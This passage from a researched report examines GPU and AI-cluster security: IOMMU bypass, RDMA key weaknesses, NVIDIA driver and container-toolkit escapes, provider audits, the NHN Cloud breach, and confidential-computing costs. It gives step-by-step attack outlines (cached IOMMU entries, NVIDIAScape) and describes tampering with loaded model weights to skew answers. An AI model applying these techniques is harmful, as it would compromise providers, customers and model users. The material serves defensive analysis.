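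| Strict | Every access | Removes only the withdrawn entry, immediately |

Deferred mode is faster because one clearing covers many withdrawals of access, but the device can still briefly reach memory after losing permission to use it. In either mode, clearing rarely slows a program that keeps the same buffers for hours.

In 2017, several major Linux distributions, including Ubuntu and Red Hat, came with Intel's IOMMU turned off, and some server makers also disabled it in the BIOS, the firmware that starts the machine. Schneier (2026) reports in *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* that the IOMMU is still off by default in the BIOS. This leaves the host open to attacks like GeForge and GDDRHammer, though GPUBreach succeeded even with the IOMMU on.

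### Why vendors advise relaxing the checks

Direct transfers between devices conflict with the IOMMU, partly because it can translate addresses. NVIDIA's developer guide for GPUDirect RDMA states that physical addresses must be the same for the GPU and the network card. An IOMMU that translates addresses breaks this condition, so the guide requires it to be off or in pass-through mode. AMD's guides for its data-centre GPUs also recommend pass-through.

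A GPU and a network card often sit behind the same PCIe switch, which can pass data between them without involving the CPU. This traffic bypasses the IOMMU, which sits on the CPU's side of the system and would otherwise check it. A PCIe feature called Access Control Services (ACS) solves this security problem by forcing the traffic up to the CPU for checking and back down again, but the detour removes much of the benefit of a direct transfer. NVIDIA's guide to NCCL, its library for communication between GPUs, warns that ACS can greatly reduce speed or even make a program hang, and advises turning it off on machines without virtualisation.

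For virtual machines, the NCCL guide instead says that ACS is needed and recommends Address Translation Services (ATS) on the network cards. With ATS, a card gets a translation from the IOMMU in advance, stores it, and marks later requests as already translated. The switch can then send those requests directly to the GPU. This restores most of the speed, but the system now trusts the card to use only translations it received from the IOMMU. Faulty or malicious firmware could make the card use others.

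The danger of relaxed settings depends on who uses the machine. A customer who rents a whole server and runs only their own software takes on little extra risk, since an attacker who controls the GPU code already has access to that customer's work. On a server where several people have ordinary accounts or containers, the same settings remove the last barrier between a compromised GPU and the OS kernel. Linux limits the damage by applying pass-through only to devices that the host itself uses, so the IOMMU still checks memory access by a GPU assigned to a virtual machine.

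### GPU malware that got past the IOMMU

Zhu and colleagues showed that even an active IOMMU can fail against an attacker who has briefly been able to load code into the OS kernel, for example through a security flaw. Such an attacker could already do anything on the machine, but moves to the GPU to stay hidden. Security tools look for changes in the kernel and its page tables, and the researchers knew of none that detected malware on a GPU.

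In one version, the attacker altered NVIDIA's running driver to skip its permission check after a secret sequence of requests. An ordinary program could later use that sequence to give a GPU kernel access to any part of main memory. The researchers used this to raise a program's privileges and change another program's code, which the CPU treats as read-only. A second version put the malicious code in one of the small processors that manage the GPU, where a search of CPU and GPU memory wouldn't find it. NVIDIA has since required its own signature on much of this firmware, which should make the second version considerably harder.

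Both versions worked directly with the IOMMU off or in pass-through mode. To get past an active IOMMU, the researchers used its cache of translations:

1. While in control of the OS kernel, the attacker adds a forbidden entry to the IOMMU's page table.
2. A GPU kernel uses the entry once, which puts a copy in the cache.
3. The attacker removes the entry from the page table.
4. The GPU continues to use the cached copy, and the page table shows no trace of it.

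The attack worked in strict mode, which many considered the safest setting. Strict mode removes only the cache entries that the kernel tells it to remove, and the attacker never gives that instruction. Deferred mode stopped the attack because it regularly empties the whole cache. But an attacker who controls the kernel could switch from deferred to strict mode by changing a single value.

The forbidden entry lasted until other devices' translations pushed it out of the cache. On a machine with an idle network connection, it was still there after a day, when the researchers ended the test. With web radio playing, it lasted an hour, and with a low-resolution video about a minute. Using the entry regularly kept it in place for at least 10 hours with the radio and an hour with the video. A higher-resolution video made the attack fail.

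A busy AI server moves far more data than a video stream, so a forbidden entry would probably disappear quickly there. The tests also used Linux versions from about 2014 and 2015. They are weak evidence about how long such malware could survive today, but the OS kernel still configures the IOMMU, so anyone who controls the kernel can undermine it.

### When the CPU and GPU share memory

The IOMMU also can't help when the driver itself gives the GPU too much access to memory. This is the problem with Heterogeneous Memory Management (HMM), the Linux feature that Roh and colleagues used to take over a CPU program from the GPU.

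CUDA programs can make data available to both the CPU and GPU in three ways. With explicit copying, the GPU can access only the data the program copies to it. With managed memory, the program marks certain allocations as shared, and the driver moves them between the processors as needed. HMM lets the GPU access all of the program's ordinary memory without any marking.

When a GPU kernel running under HMM uses an address that isn't in GPU memory, the GPU signals a page fault and the driver moves the corresponding page from main memory to the GPU. The move fails only if the CPU program has no memory at that address. The driver doesn't check whether the programmer intended to share the data, so it moves passwords and return addresses the same way it moves the input matrix. The IOMMU treats the transfer as legitimate because the driver set it up.

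Roh and colleagues tested the attack on an RTX 4060 with driver version 570. They exploited an error that they had added to PyTorch themselves, modelled on a known flaw. The Chrome test required a larger assumption, because WebGPU doesn't let web pages run general CUDA code and the researchers had to build their GPU kernel into the browser. The test shows what hostile GPU code could do inside Chrome, but no web page could have carried out the attack as it stood. The researchers reported the problem to NVIDIA in June 2025.

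The SHELL defence makes the driver refuse page faults for memory that the program never meant to share. The driver moves memory in 64 KB blocks, so if a shared array and a password were in the same block, a permitted request for the array would also move the password. SHELL's compiler therefore places shared data in blocks of its own.

Handling a page fault took 109 microseconds with SHELL and 97 without it, an increase of 12 percent. Page faults are rare enough that a complete program slowed down much less. An NVIDIA application that processes climate data took 3.14 seconds instead of 3.11, about 1 percent longer, and used no extra GPU memory. This was the only full application timed, and a program that constantly moves data between the processors could slow down more.

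SHELL doesn't stop an attacker from taking over the GPU kernel or corrupting a model in GPU memory. To use it, developers must recompile their CPU programs, and operators must install a modified driver. Turning HMM off would be simpler for software that copies its data explicitly, as most machine-learning programs do.

### Access keys between machines

RDMA extends direct memory access to the network. The network card distinguishes one remote user from another, because neither machine's IOMMU can. When a program registers memory for remote use, the card issues a 32-bit access key, and the program sends the key and the memory's address to its partner. Each later request includes the key, the address and the connection number. The receiving card checks these values and carries out the request without interrupting the CPU.

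This design is secure only if nobody hostile can see or forge packets. The standard protocols send the key in plain text, and the network card cannot cryptographically verify who sent a request. An attacker who sees one packet therefore learns the values needed to write to the same memory.

*ReDMArk* (Rothenberger, Taranov and colleagues, 2021) examined how well these checks work in practice. Guessing a random 32-bit key should be slow, because it has about 4.3 billion possible values and a wrong guess normally breaks the connection. But the researchers found that common network cards and drivers issued keys in predictable patterns and numbered connections in sequence. They used these weaknesses to forge packets, access memory without permission and cut off other users' connections.

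A server can make the problem worse by putting all its clients' connections in one "protection domain". A key works for any connection in the same domain, so each client can use the others' keys. Rothenberger and colleagues recommend random keys and connection numbers, and a separate domain for each client. Separate domains need no new hardware, but they make servers with thousands of clients more complicated.

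Some of these attacks required administrator rights on a machine in the network to forge packets. *NeVerMore* (2022), by Taranov, Rothenberger and colleagues, showed that a user without such rights could insert packets into any RDMA connection on the local machine's network card, and the OS kernel could not prevent it. The researchers used this to read and write blocks on remote storage that the user had no right to access. An operating system would normally stop one user from sending data through another's connection, but RDMA requests don't pass through it.

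GPUDirect makes an attack more serious because the registered memory may hold model weights or customers' text. A remote write to GPU memory makes no system call that the receiving machine could log, and the model would use the changed values. Nobody appears to have demonstrated such an attack on a production AI cluster. Encrypting RDMA traffic would protect the keys and data in transit, and some newer network cards support this.

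### Keeping customers apart on a cluster

Because RDMA provides so little protection within a network, cloud providers mainly try to keep customers from reaching each other at all. The method depends on the type of network.

In InfiniBand, a network designed for fast clusters, a central program called the subnet manager assigns each network card to one or more partitions. Every packet carries a 16-bit partition key. Fifteen bits identify the partition, which allows about 32,000 of them, and the remaining bit shows whether the sender is a full or limited member. Limited members can communicate with full members but not with each other, which suits a storage server shared by many customers. Cards reject packets from partitions they don't belong to.

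The partition key isn't secret, so the protection it offers depends on who controls the network cards. A customer with full control of a rented server might try to change the card's settings or impersonate the subnet manager. Providers can guard against this by having the switches check partition keys too, and by requiring a separate management key to reconfigure the network.

On Ethernet, RDMA traffic travels inside ordinary network packets, so providers can isolate it with the same virtual networks they use for other traffic. The older kind, VLAN, has a 12-bit label and allows about 4,000 networks, while VXLAN has a 24-bit label and allows about 16 million, enough for a large cloud. The provider has to apply these labels somewhere the customer can't interfere. The hypervisor or the network card can apply them for a virtual machine, but if the customer rents a server with no hypervisor,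 the provider has to use the switch or a separate processor on the network card that only the provider controls.

Either system can keep customers apart if the provider configures it correctly, but neither separates machines within a partition. One compromised server can still use the weaknesses that ReDMArk describes to attack the customer's other servers in that partition. A training job that runs on thousands of GPUs usually places them all in one partition, because any GPU may need to exchange data with any other.

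### Changing a model's answers while it runs

In October 2026 the security company Eclypsium demonstrated what an attacker could do after getting past these protections by altering a model's weights in memory after the model had loaded. Eclypsium's *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes the work as a partnership with NVIDIA. According to 何 (2026), in *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安*, one change made the model rate a Chinese invasion of Taiwan as more likely. In another test, an altered model advised someone with chest pain to stay at home instead of seeking medical help immediately.

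These changes were subtler than those in the experiments described earlier, which mostly reduced models to random guessing, so an operator might take much longer to notice them. Geller (2026), in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*, quotes Eclypsium's report on another possibility, that an attacker could bias a coding model towards choosing unsafe software components.

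Eclypsium's attacker needed extensive access beforehand. According to Eclypsium's report, quoted in International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026), "a sufficiently privileged component" can change the weights after the usual checks have finished. Such a component could be the OS kernel, the GPU driver or the firmware of a device with access to memory. Geller reports that the host machine is the easiest target. Eclypsium says the attack takes less than a minute, presumably not counting the time needed to gain those privileges. The demonstration therefore shows how much damage a break-in could do but gives little evidence of how likely one is.

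According to 何, NVIDIA replied that the industry already knew about such scenarios and that strong memory-access protections block this route. The reply is reasonable if the attacker controls only another customer's GPU program or a single device, and if the IOMMU and similar protections are on. It is much less convincing if the attacker controls the OS kernel, because the kernel sets up the IOMMU and the driver can write to GPU memory. Among GPU protections, only confidential computing aims to withstand that attacker.

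Eclypsium has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells security monitoring: in June 2025, it announced a product that monitors the firmware and hardware of AI data centres, including NVIDIA GPUs and servers (Eclypsium, 2025). Two independent hardware-security experts endorsed the findings, and the central claim agrees with what Zhu and colleagues showed in 2017. Eclypsium also says the problem isn't specific to NVIDIA, which is plausible because any accelerator must keep a model's weights in memory that some privileged software can change.

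## Can a GPU customer break into the provider's machines?

A GPU customer can break into the provider's machines if the provider separates customers only with containers and falls behind on updates. Researchers have used one flaw in NVIDIA's container software against more than ten cloud companies. In December 2026, the South Korean provider NHN Cloud reported that attackers had entered its containers through flaws in NVIDIA's GPU driver. It also found malware on its hypervisors.

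Giving each customer a virtual machine is the best defence today, because the GPU driver can then run inside that virtual machine instead of on the provider's machine. It doesn't protect against careless configuration, which caused the worst failures in a 2026 test of 25 providers.

### Why a container needs the driver

Containers share the host's OS kernel, which prevents each container from seeing other programs' files, processes and devices. Providers usually also limit the system calls a container can make. A web server works well within tight limits, but a GPU program needs looser ones because it has to send setup requests to the privileged part of the driver.

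Most of these requests use one system call, ioctl, which passes a command to a device's driver. Linux can filter system calls by their number and their direct arguments, but the filter can't read data that an argument points to. NVIDIA's driver accepts many commands through the same few ioctl requests and reads the command from that data. An ordinary filter therefore has to block the GPU entirely or let nearly every command through.

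The driver source code that NVIDIA published in 2022 is roughly a million lines long. It supports several generations of GPU and handles memory, queues, MIG partitions, links between GPUs and error recovery. All of it runs with full kernel privileges, and nothing separates it from the kernel code that confines containers. An attacker who can corrupt the driver's memory may therefore be able to change the kernel's record of what a container is allowed to do.

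Kernel bypass doesn't reduce this risk. A normal program calls the driver mainly during setup, but a hostile one can call it any number of times, with any data.

### Serious driver flaws in 2026

NVIDIA issued at least three security bulletins for its GPU drivers in 2026, in January, May and September. The May bulletin fixed 14 flaws, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia tells users to update GPU drivers now or face possible attack*. The most severe, CVE-2026-24187, scored 8.8 out of 10. (A CVE number identifies a flaw in a public catalogue.) It is a "use-after-free" flaw in the Linux driver, meaning the driver keeps using a piece of memory after releasing it. If attackers can put their own data in that memory before the driver uses it again, the driver will use that data as if it were valid.

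The catalogue entry, MITRE's *CVE-2026-24187*, states that an attacker needs only local access and low privileges, which a customer who can run programs in a GPU container usually has. According to the entry, an attack can also affect more than the vulnerable component. This makes a container escape plausible but unproven, because the entry doesn't specify which requests trigger the flaw.

Another flaw fixed in May let a user improperly access GPU resources through the privileged part of the driver, according to MITRE's *CVE-2026-24190*. CVELogic, a vulnerability database, lists a third flaw in the code that manages MIG partitions. The hardware keeps these partitions separate, but the driver still has to set up the separation correctly.

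On 30 September, NVIDIA published five more high-severity driver flaws. Most allow an attacker to run code and gain privileges, according to ThreatRoundup's *NVIDIA Driver Bugs Opened the Door to NHN Cloud's Hypervisor* (2026). NVIDIA credits outside researchers with reporting some of the five and its own security team with finding at least one.

Published flaws across all NVIDIA products rose from 34 in 2024 to 174 in 2025 and 418 so far in 2026, according to the tracking site stack.watch. The increase doesn't show that the driver has become less safe, because NVIDIA has released much more AI software and more people are examining it. In *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security*, Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt (2026) found no clear rise in the quarterly total for five widely used programs, including the NVIDIA driver. They did find a surge across NVIDIA's and AMD's AI software as a whole, and thought faster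 development and heavier use best explained it.

### The container toolkit

Before a GPU program can start in a container, the container needs the GPU's device files and the matching driver library. On NVIDIA systems, the NVIDIA Container Toolkit adds them. The toolkit needs root access to the host to do this, and it works on a container image (the package of files and settings from which a container starts) that the customer may have written. Two serious flaws came from trusting that image too much.

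The first, CVE-2024-0132, arose because the toolkit checked a file location in the image and used it a moment later without checking it again. A specially built image could change the location in between and gain access to the host's files. NVIDIA released a fix on 26 September 2024 for the toolkit and for GPU Operator, which installs the toolkit across a cluster. The security company S2W knew of no real attacks when it published *NVIDIA Vulnerability* (2025). The fix was incomplete, and NVIDIA issued another in February 2025.

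The second flaw, CVE-2025-23266, is also known as NVIDIAScape, a name from the security company Wiz. It involved a hook, a small program that the container software runs at a set point while preparing a container. Nanos and colleagues describe how it worked:

1. The customer supplies an image with a setting that tells programs to load an extra library when they start.
2. The container software runs NVIDIA's hook as root on the host, and the hook inherits the image's settings.
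3. The hook looks for the library in its working directory, which contains the customer's files.
4. The customer's library runs as root on the host before the container has started.

The attack doesn't need GPU code or a driver bug. NVIDIA blocked it in version 1.17.8 of the toolkit by keeping such settings away from the hook.

Both flaws exposed providers that ran customers' own images and separated customers only by containers. In the conference talk *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, Ben-Sasson and Riancho (2025) described using one toolkit flaw to compromise more than ten cloud providers. They compared three of these providers. At Azure Container Instances, they couldn't reach other customers. At Replicate, they reached a limited amount of data, and the company detected them. At DigitalOcean's Paperspace, they gained access to every customer's models, secrets and source code. The damage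 varied widely, so the providers' other protections evidently mattered a great deal.

### Tests of 25 providers

Nanos and colleagues work for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that rates "neoclouds", cloud companies that mainly rent out GPUs. From April to July 2026 they tested 32 clusters from 25 providers. They compared software versions with the minimum versions in public security bulletins, checked the configuration, and built working attacks for some known flaws. They did not look for new flaws, and some of those they used had been public for more than three years.

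The researchers saw information about other customers, gained root access from inside containers and read other customers' data. At one provider, they used one customer account to run code in another account's environment. They owned both accounts, so they didn't attack a real customer. The table separates problems with GPU software from other mistakes.

| Problem | Did it involve GPU software? | What it exposed |
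| --- | --- | --- |
| Old container toolkit | Yes | Root access to the machine beneath the container |
| Old NVIDIA driver | Yes | Known flaws; no attack described |
| Wrong InfiniBand keys | No, but common in AI clusters | Names of other customers' machines |
| Customer access to the network card's own computer | No, but common in AI clusters | A route to the controls that separate networks; no attack described |
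| Shared cluster management | Partly | Code execution in another customer's environment |
| One key for all monitoring data | No | Activity records of every customer |

The toolkit attack from 2025 still worked at several providers a year later. In those tests, the container ran inside a virtual machine. The researchers gained root access to the virtual machine but didn't try to break out of it. They say in their summary that they broke out of virtual machines as well as containers, but they give no example of a virtual machine breakout.

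The most serious case resulted mainly from ordinary cloud mistakes. The provider used vCluster, which gives each customer a separate control panel for Kubernetes, a system that runs containers across many machines. The customers' containers still shared machines, against the advice of vCluster, which warns that a separate control panel doesn't stop a customer from escaping a container on a shared machine. The provider had also exposed the service that controls each machine to the public internet and failed to block traffic between customers. Its software, including NVIDIA's GPU Operator, was more than two years old.

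Nanos and colleagues found three possible ways to run code in another customer's environment and built one of them in an afternoon. They don't say whether it used the old GPU software. One of the real customers on that system sold access to language models. An attacker could have read its users' prompts and changed the answers. If a user's coding assistant ran commands from those answers without asking, the attacker could also have run commands on that user's computer.

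At another provider, the monitoring page showed each customer only their own records, but the key the page used could read every customer's. The records included GPU use, project names and the number of requests to language models. The customers included banks, universities and a national intelligence agency. The researchers don't report finding prompts or model weights there.

Two providers had misconfigured the partition keys that separate customers on an InfiniBand network. At one, a query listed 532 names of machines and other endpoints, some belonging to other customers. At the other, the researchers' four machines couldn't reach each other in a basic connection test but could discover 80 machines on the network.

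The network-card problem matters most for customers who rent a whole server. NVIDIA's BlueField cards contain a small computer that often keeps customers' networks separate. By default, this computer is set to trust the server's administrator, and on a rented server the administrator is the customer. Nanos and colleagues found at least one server where the customer could reach the card's computer. Reinstalling the server doesn't reset the card, so one customer's changes could still be there for the next customer.

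SemiAnalysis told every provider what it had found and gave them 90 days to fix the problems, which they all did. In its published account, SemiAnalysis doesn't name most of the providers or say how many failed each test, so we can't tell how common any of these problems is. It does name Azure, which has a high overall rating but had a driver below the minimum version in the environments that SemiAnalysis tested with Kubernetes and another job manager.

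The sample may also be unusual. Providers knew SemiAnalysis would grade them, so they had a reason to prepare, but one said its network key was missing because it had rushed to get the machines ready for testing. SemiAnalysis sells research on this industry, so dramatic findings help its business. Still, the tests are good evidence that some providers leave known flaws unfixed long after a fix exists.

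### The NHN Cloud breach

NHN Cloud disclosed its breach on 6 December 2026. The attack hit its data centre in Gwangju, which runs AI work for about 200 institutions and businesses. The first known attempt came at about 5:25 a.m. on 29 November, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV's *英伟达GPU，被曝存在安全漏洞* (2026).

According to NHN Cloud, the attackers used flaws in some NVIDIA GPU drivers to enter containers. The company later found malware on hypervisors, and its records showed that some customers' virtual machines on a compromised hypervisor had communicated with outside addresses. It had not confirmed any leak of personal data.

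Reports differ on whether the attack exposed customers' other data. Faisal (2026), in *Hackers Breach South Korea's National AI Data Center*, writes that it exposed the contents of services on the affected machines. 东方财富网's *英伟达GPU驱动漏洞成突破口 韩国云厂商称数据中心遭网络攻击* (2026) describes those contents only as at risk. The second account fits the known facts better, because contact with an outside address doesn't show what data left the machine.

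NHN Cloud blocked two addresses, cut off the machines the attackers had used and revoked credentials it believed had leaked. It also shut down an interface to a compromised management tool. The company reported the attack to the Korea Internet & Security Agency and began notifying affected customers.

The company has not disclosed:

- which driver flaws the attackers used, or which driver versions had them
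- how the attackers got from a container to the hypervisors
- how many customers the attack affected
- who the attackers were.

The unexplained step from the container to the hypervisors matters most for judging GPU security. If the driver ran inside a customer's virtual machine, a driver flaw would normally have given the attackers control of that machine only. They would have needed another way into the hypervisor, possibly the compromised management tool and leaked credentials. If the driver ran on the host, the same flaw could have let them get much further. KBY Technologies' *NHN Cloud Nvidia GPU Driver Breach* (2026) reports that NHN Cloud did not connect the attack to the container toolkit flaws.

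It is also unclear whether a patch would have prevented the breach. The attack began two months after NVIDIA published the September driver flaws, but ThreatRoundup notes that nobody has said whether the attackers used any of them. They could instead have used an older flaw or one that NVIDIA didn't know about.

### Which defences help?

Providers can fix known flaws, put another barrier around the driver, or reduce the number of flaws in the driver itself.

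| Defence | What it does | Main cost | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt patching | Removes known flaws | Interrupted jobs and testing | Unknown flaws and bad configuration |
| Virtual machine per customer | Keeps the driver off the host if the customer has a whole GPU | Idle GPUs | Flaws in the hypervisor, vGPU software or management tools |
| Filtering driver requests | Blocks commands that programs don't need | Constant maintenance; some programs won't run | Flaws in permitted commands |
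| A driver in a memory-safe language | Prevents many memory errors | Years of development | Wrong permissions and firmware flaws |

Patching takes little GPU time. OSG, the research computing network, warned its members in May that some driver updates require them to restart GPU jobs or reboot machines, and told them to update shared systems first. If each of three updates a year took a machine out of service for 18 minutes, the average recovery time mentioned earlier, the loss would be:

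3 × 18 minutes = 54 minutes a year ≈ 0.01% of the machine's time

Besides installing a new driver, a provider has to test it and find a time to interrupt customers, some of whom run training jobs for weeks. Most of the providers that SemiAnalysis tested patched on a fixed cycle of a month or longer, and only a handful automatically tracked security bulletins.

A month is a long time once a flaw is public, because attackers can work from the published description. Nanos and colleagues wrote most of their test attacks this way, by hand or with open-weight AI models. The models sometimes refused or produced attacks that didn't work, but attackers can use them too. NVIDIA gives some providers advance notice of flaws under a confidentiality agreement, and SemiAnalysis recommends that every provider join that programme.

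Giving each customer a separate virtual machine also protects the host against undiscovered driver flaws, if each virtual machine has a whole GPU and runs its own copy of the driver. The main drawback is the GPU capacity that customers leave idle.

Sharing a GPU among virtual machines recovers some of that capacity but brings NVIDIA's software back onto the host. GCVE's *CVE-2025-23284* (2025) describes a flaw that let a malicious virtual machine overflow a buffer in NVIDIA's Virtual GPU Manager, which might have let it run its own code there. The US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no known attacks using the flaw. Even when each virtual machine has whole GPUs, SemiAnalysis considers it risky to rely on virtual machines as the only barrier on shared hardware, though less risky than relying on containers.

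Providers that want to keep using containers can filter driver requests more precisely. gVisor, a Google project, places a second kernel between the container and the host. This kernel is written in a memory-safe language. It receives the container's system calls and handles many of them itself. gVisor's nvproxy component reads the data inside each request to NVIDIA's driver and forwards only the commands it recognises.

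Using nvproxy should hardly slow down a language model, because the GPU work itself doesn't pass through it. For the same reason, nvproxy can't monitor what the GPU is doing. NVIDIA also changes the format of its driver requests between versions, so gVisor's developers have to add support for each version, which can delay an urgent driver update.

nvproxy reduces the number of ways to attack the driver, but the permitted commands still reach the same privileged code. A use-after-free in a command that every CUDA program needs would remain open. Filtering also does little about flaws like NVIDIAScape, because the toolkit does its work on the host before the customer's program starts.

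Replacing the driver would go further. Linux developers are writing Nova, a driver for NVIDIA GPUs released since 2018, in Rust. Rust's compiler rejects most code that could use memory after releasing it or write past the end of an array. If NVIDIA had written its driver in Rust, the compiler would probably have caught CVE-2026-24187. It would have been less likely to catch CVE-2026-24190, because code can give a user access to the wrong GPU resource without making a memory error.

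Nova can also be smaller than NVIDIA's driver because it doesn't support older GPUs and leaves much of the work to NVIDIA's firmware on the GPU. That moves code out of the OS kernel, but the provider still has to trust the firmware, which controls a device that can access main memory. Parts of Nova that communicate directly with the hardware also have to use "unsafe" Rust, which the compiler checks less strictly.

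Nova isn't yet practical for most AI clouds because CUDA's libraries depend on NVIDIA's own driver. Either Nova would need to support those libraries or NVIDIA would have to adapt them. NVIDIA could instead rewrite the most exposed parts of its existing driver in Rust, starting with the code that handles requests from users. That would protect providers sooner than replacing the whole driver, though most of the old code would still run inside the OS kernel.

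## What does confidential computing on GPUs protect, and what does it cost?

Confidential computing protects a customer's model and data from the cloud provider's software and administrators. It encrypts data moving between the CPU and the GPU and blocks outside access to the GPU's memory. Well-configured language-model services usually lose less than 8 percent of their speed, but software that hasn't been adapted can lose more than a third. Someone who can open the machine can defeat the protection with equipment that costs less than $1,000. Confidential computing also doesn't protect against errors in the customer's own software.

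### How it works on Hopper GPUs

NVIDIA introduced confidential computing on its GPUs with the Hopper generation, which includes the H100. The feature also requires a CPU that can run the customer's program in a confidential virtual machine, encrypting the machine's memory with a key that the hypervisor never receives. Intel calls this CPU technology TDX, and AMD calls it SEV-SNP. The GPU driver runs inside the virtual machine, so the provider can't modify it to read GPU commands the way Yan and colleagues did on their own computer.

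NVIDIA has published few details. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a paper first titled *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, worked out the rest from driver code, patents and experiments on an H100. Starting a confidential GPU takes five steps:

1. The GPU resets into confidential mode and loads only firmware that NVIDIA has signed.
2. The driver and the GPU agree on a shared secret and derive 44 encryption keys from it.
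3. The virtual machine requests a signed report on the GPU's firmware and settings.
4. It checks the signature and compares the report with reference values from NVIDIA.
5. If everything matches, it allows CUDA programs to run.

The third and fourth steps are called attestation. The GPU signs the report with a key derived from a secret that NVIDIA builds into each chip. An online NVIDIA service then confirms that the company hasn't revoked the chip's certificate. The CPU produces a similar report about the virtual machine. A customer can have both reports checked together, for example through an Intel service that verifies the CPU's report and forwards the GPU's to NVIDIA.

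The GPU can't read the virtual machine's private memory, so data passes through a staging buffer that both can reach. Software in the virtual machine encrypts the data and puts it in the buffer. The GPU fetches it by DMA and decrypts it into a protected region of its own memory. Results return the same way. Each message includes a code that reveals tampering, and a running count prevents the host from replaying an old message.

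An administrator on the host can normally read and change the GPU's control registers and memory. Confidential mode blocks nearly all of this access. In Gu and colleagues' scans of the H100's registers from the host, turning it on cut the share that returned a non-zero value from 7.94 percent to 0.02 percent. The host could still read 1,042 fields, and NVIDIA hasn't documented what they all do.

The H100 does not encrypt data in its own memory, because the compute units need to work on it in readable form. The memory chips are in the same package as the processor, and trying to tap the connections between them would probably destroy the GPU.

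### What Blackwell and later chips change

A large model needs several GPUs. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains that Hopper's multi-GPU mode assigns all eight GPUs in a server to one virtual machine but doesn't encrypt the NVLink connections between them. NVIDIA left out this encryption for speed. A reply in *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, confirms that a physical attacker could read the traffic, though equipment for tapping NVLink may be hard to find.

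Blackwell GPUs encrypt NVLink in hardware.

| Data | Hopper | Blackwell |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The virtual machine's main memory | Encrypted by the CPU | Encrypted by the CPU |
| Transfers between CPU and GPU | Encrypted, through a staging buffer | The same, with a direct encrypted route planned |
| Transfers between GPUs over NVLink | Not encrypted | Encrypted |
| The GPU's own memory | Not encrypted | Encrypted on some cards |

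The last row needs explanation. NVIDIA states in its release notes for a single-GPU Blackwell mode that the GPU encrypts its traffic with external video memory. This probably refers to workstation and server cards such as the RTX PRO 6000, whose memory chips are outside the GPU package. The B200's memory is inside the package, like the H100's. Asad and Grunseid (2026) write in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* that the B200's memory is encrypted too, but they didn't test this, and the claim doesn't fit NVIDIA's approach on the H100.

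Blackwell can also support a direct encrypted connection to the virtual machine's private memory, without a staging buffer, but the CPU and operating system must support it too. Linux gained the first parts in February 2026, but Asad and Grunseid still had to use staging buffers in their tests that year. For the next generation, NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* promises near-normal speed across a whole Vera Rubin NVL72 rack.

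### Why small models lose more speed

Confidential mode hardly slows calculations inside the GPU, but it does slow communication with the GPU. How much a program slows down therefore depends on how much it communicates with the GPU for each unit of calculation.

Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs*, measured the speed of three language models with the mode on and off. Their results for one request at a time on an H100 convert to these times per token:

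| Model | Normal | Confidential | Added time | Loss of speed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 7.56 ms | 8.11 ms | 0.56 ms | 6.8% |
| Phi-3, 14 billion parameters | 14.33 ms | 15.02 ms | 0.69 ms | 4.6% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 403 ms | 403 ms | Too small to measure | About 0% |

The small and medium models each lost a little over half a millisecond per token. The CPU sends the GPU a similar set of commands for each token and receives one token back, whatever the size of the model. A larger model does much more calculation in between, so the same delay is a smaller share of the total:

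0.6 ms ÷ (7.6 ms + 0.6 ms) ≈ 7%

0.6 ms ÷ (403 ms + 0.6 ms) ≈ 0.1%

The result for the 70-billion-parameter model is too favourable, however. Its weights were compressed to four bits each, or 35 GB in total. The GPU can read that much in about 9 milliseconds, so 403 milliseconds per token suggests very inefficient software. If a better program came close to 9 milliseconds, an extra 0.6 milliseconds would reduce speed by about 6 percent, so the overhead matters for large models too if they run fast.

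The first token took 19 percent longer with the smallest model, but a user wouldn't notice the increase from 24 to 29 milliseconds.

Loading a model is much slower in confidential mode, because all its weights have to pass through the encrypted route. On a B200, Asad and Grunseid measured transfers to the GPU at 3.5 to 10 GB per second in different tests, compared with 51.6 GB per second normally. An 8-billion-parameter model with 16 GB of weights would take 1.6 to 4.6 seconds to load instead of 0.3. The delay hardly matters if the model then runs for days, but it matters a great deal to a provider who keeps swapping models in and out of one GPU. For this workload, *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (2025) found that an H100's throughput was 45 to 70 percent higher without confidential mode, which means the mode reduced it by about 31 to 41 percent.

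### Launches and unadapted software

Each launch of work on the GPU also takes longer, because the commands have to be protected. Asad and Grunseid measured 3.45 microseconds per launch on a normal B200 and 15.7 in confidential mode. The extra 12 microseconds are at least six times as long as entering the OS kernel takes. In the earlier example of a model that launches 320 GPU kernels per token, they would add:

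320 × 12 µs = 3.8 ms per token

CUDA graphs reduce this delay. In a synthetic test with 181 launches per step, confidential mode made each step take 2.4 times as long. Putting the whole step in a single graph cut the slowdown to 4 percent. Real serving software falls between these two results. vLLM still made about 185 launches per step with its usual graphs, and confidential mode reduced the throughput of a 9-billion-parameter model serving eight requests by a third.

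SGLang had a different problem. It normally prepares the next step while the last token is still on its way back to the CPU, but in confidential mode it had to wait for each token to arrive, which left the GPU idle. An 8-billion-parameter model lost 34 to 39 percent of its throughput. Moving the wait to a separate CPU thread solved this. With this patch, a 72-billion-parameter model lost about 1 percent in most tests. The two models aren't directly comparable, but the patch also cut the time per token on a single GPU from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, about the same as without confidential mode.

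### Several GPUs and training

Encrypting NVLink traffic between GPUs adds overhead that better software can't remove. According to a reply in the forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, Blackwell encrypts at nearly full speed. Asad and Grunseid measured 11 to 18 percent less bandwidth in direct transfers between GPUs, and small writes took about four times as long.

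Confidential computing slows a model more when its GPUs exchange data more often. A 229-billion-parameter model on eight B200s slowed by about 3 percent when its answers were 2,048 tokens long and by 14 percent when they were 256. The GPUs exchange a lot of data while reading the prompt, and a long answer spreads that delay over more tokens. On four GPUs, the slowdown for long answers was only 1.5 percent, and the model kept 94 percent of its eight-GPU throughput.

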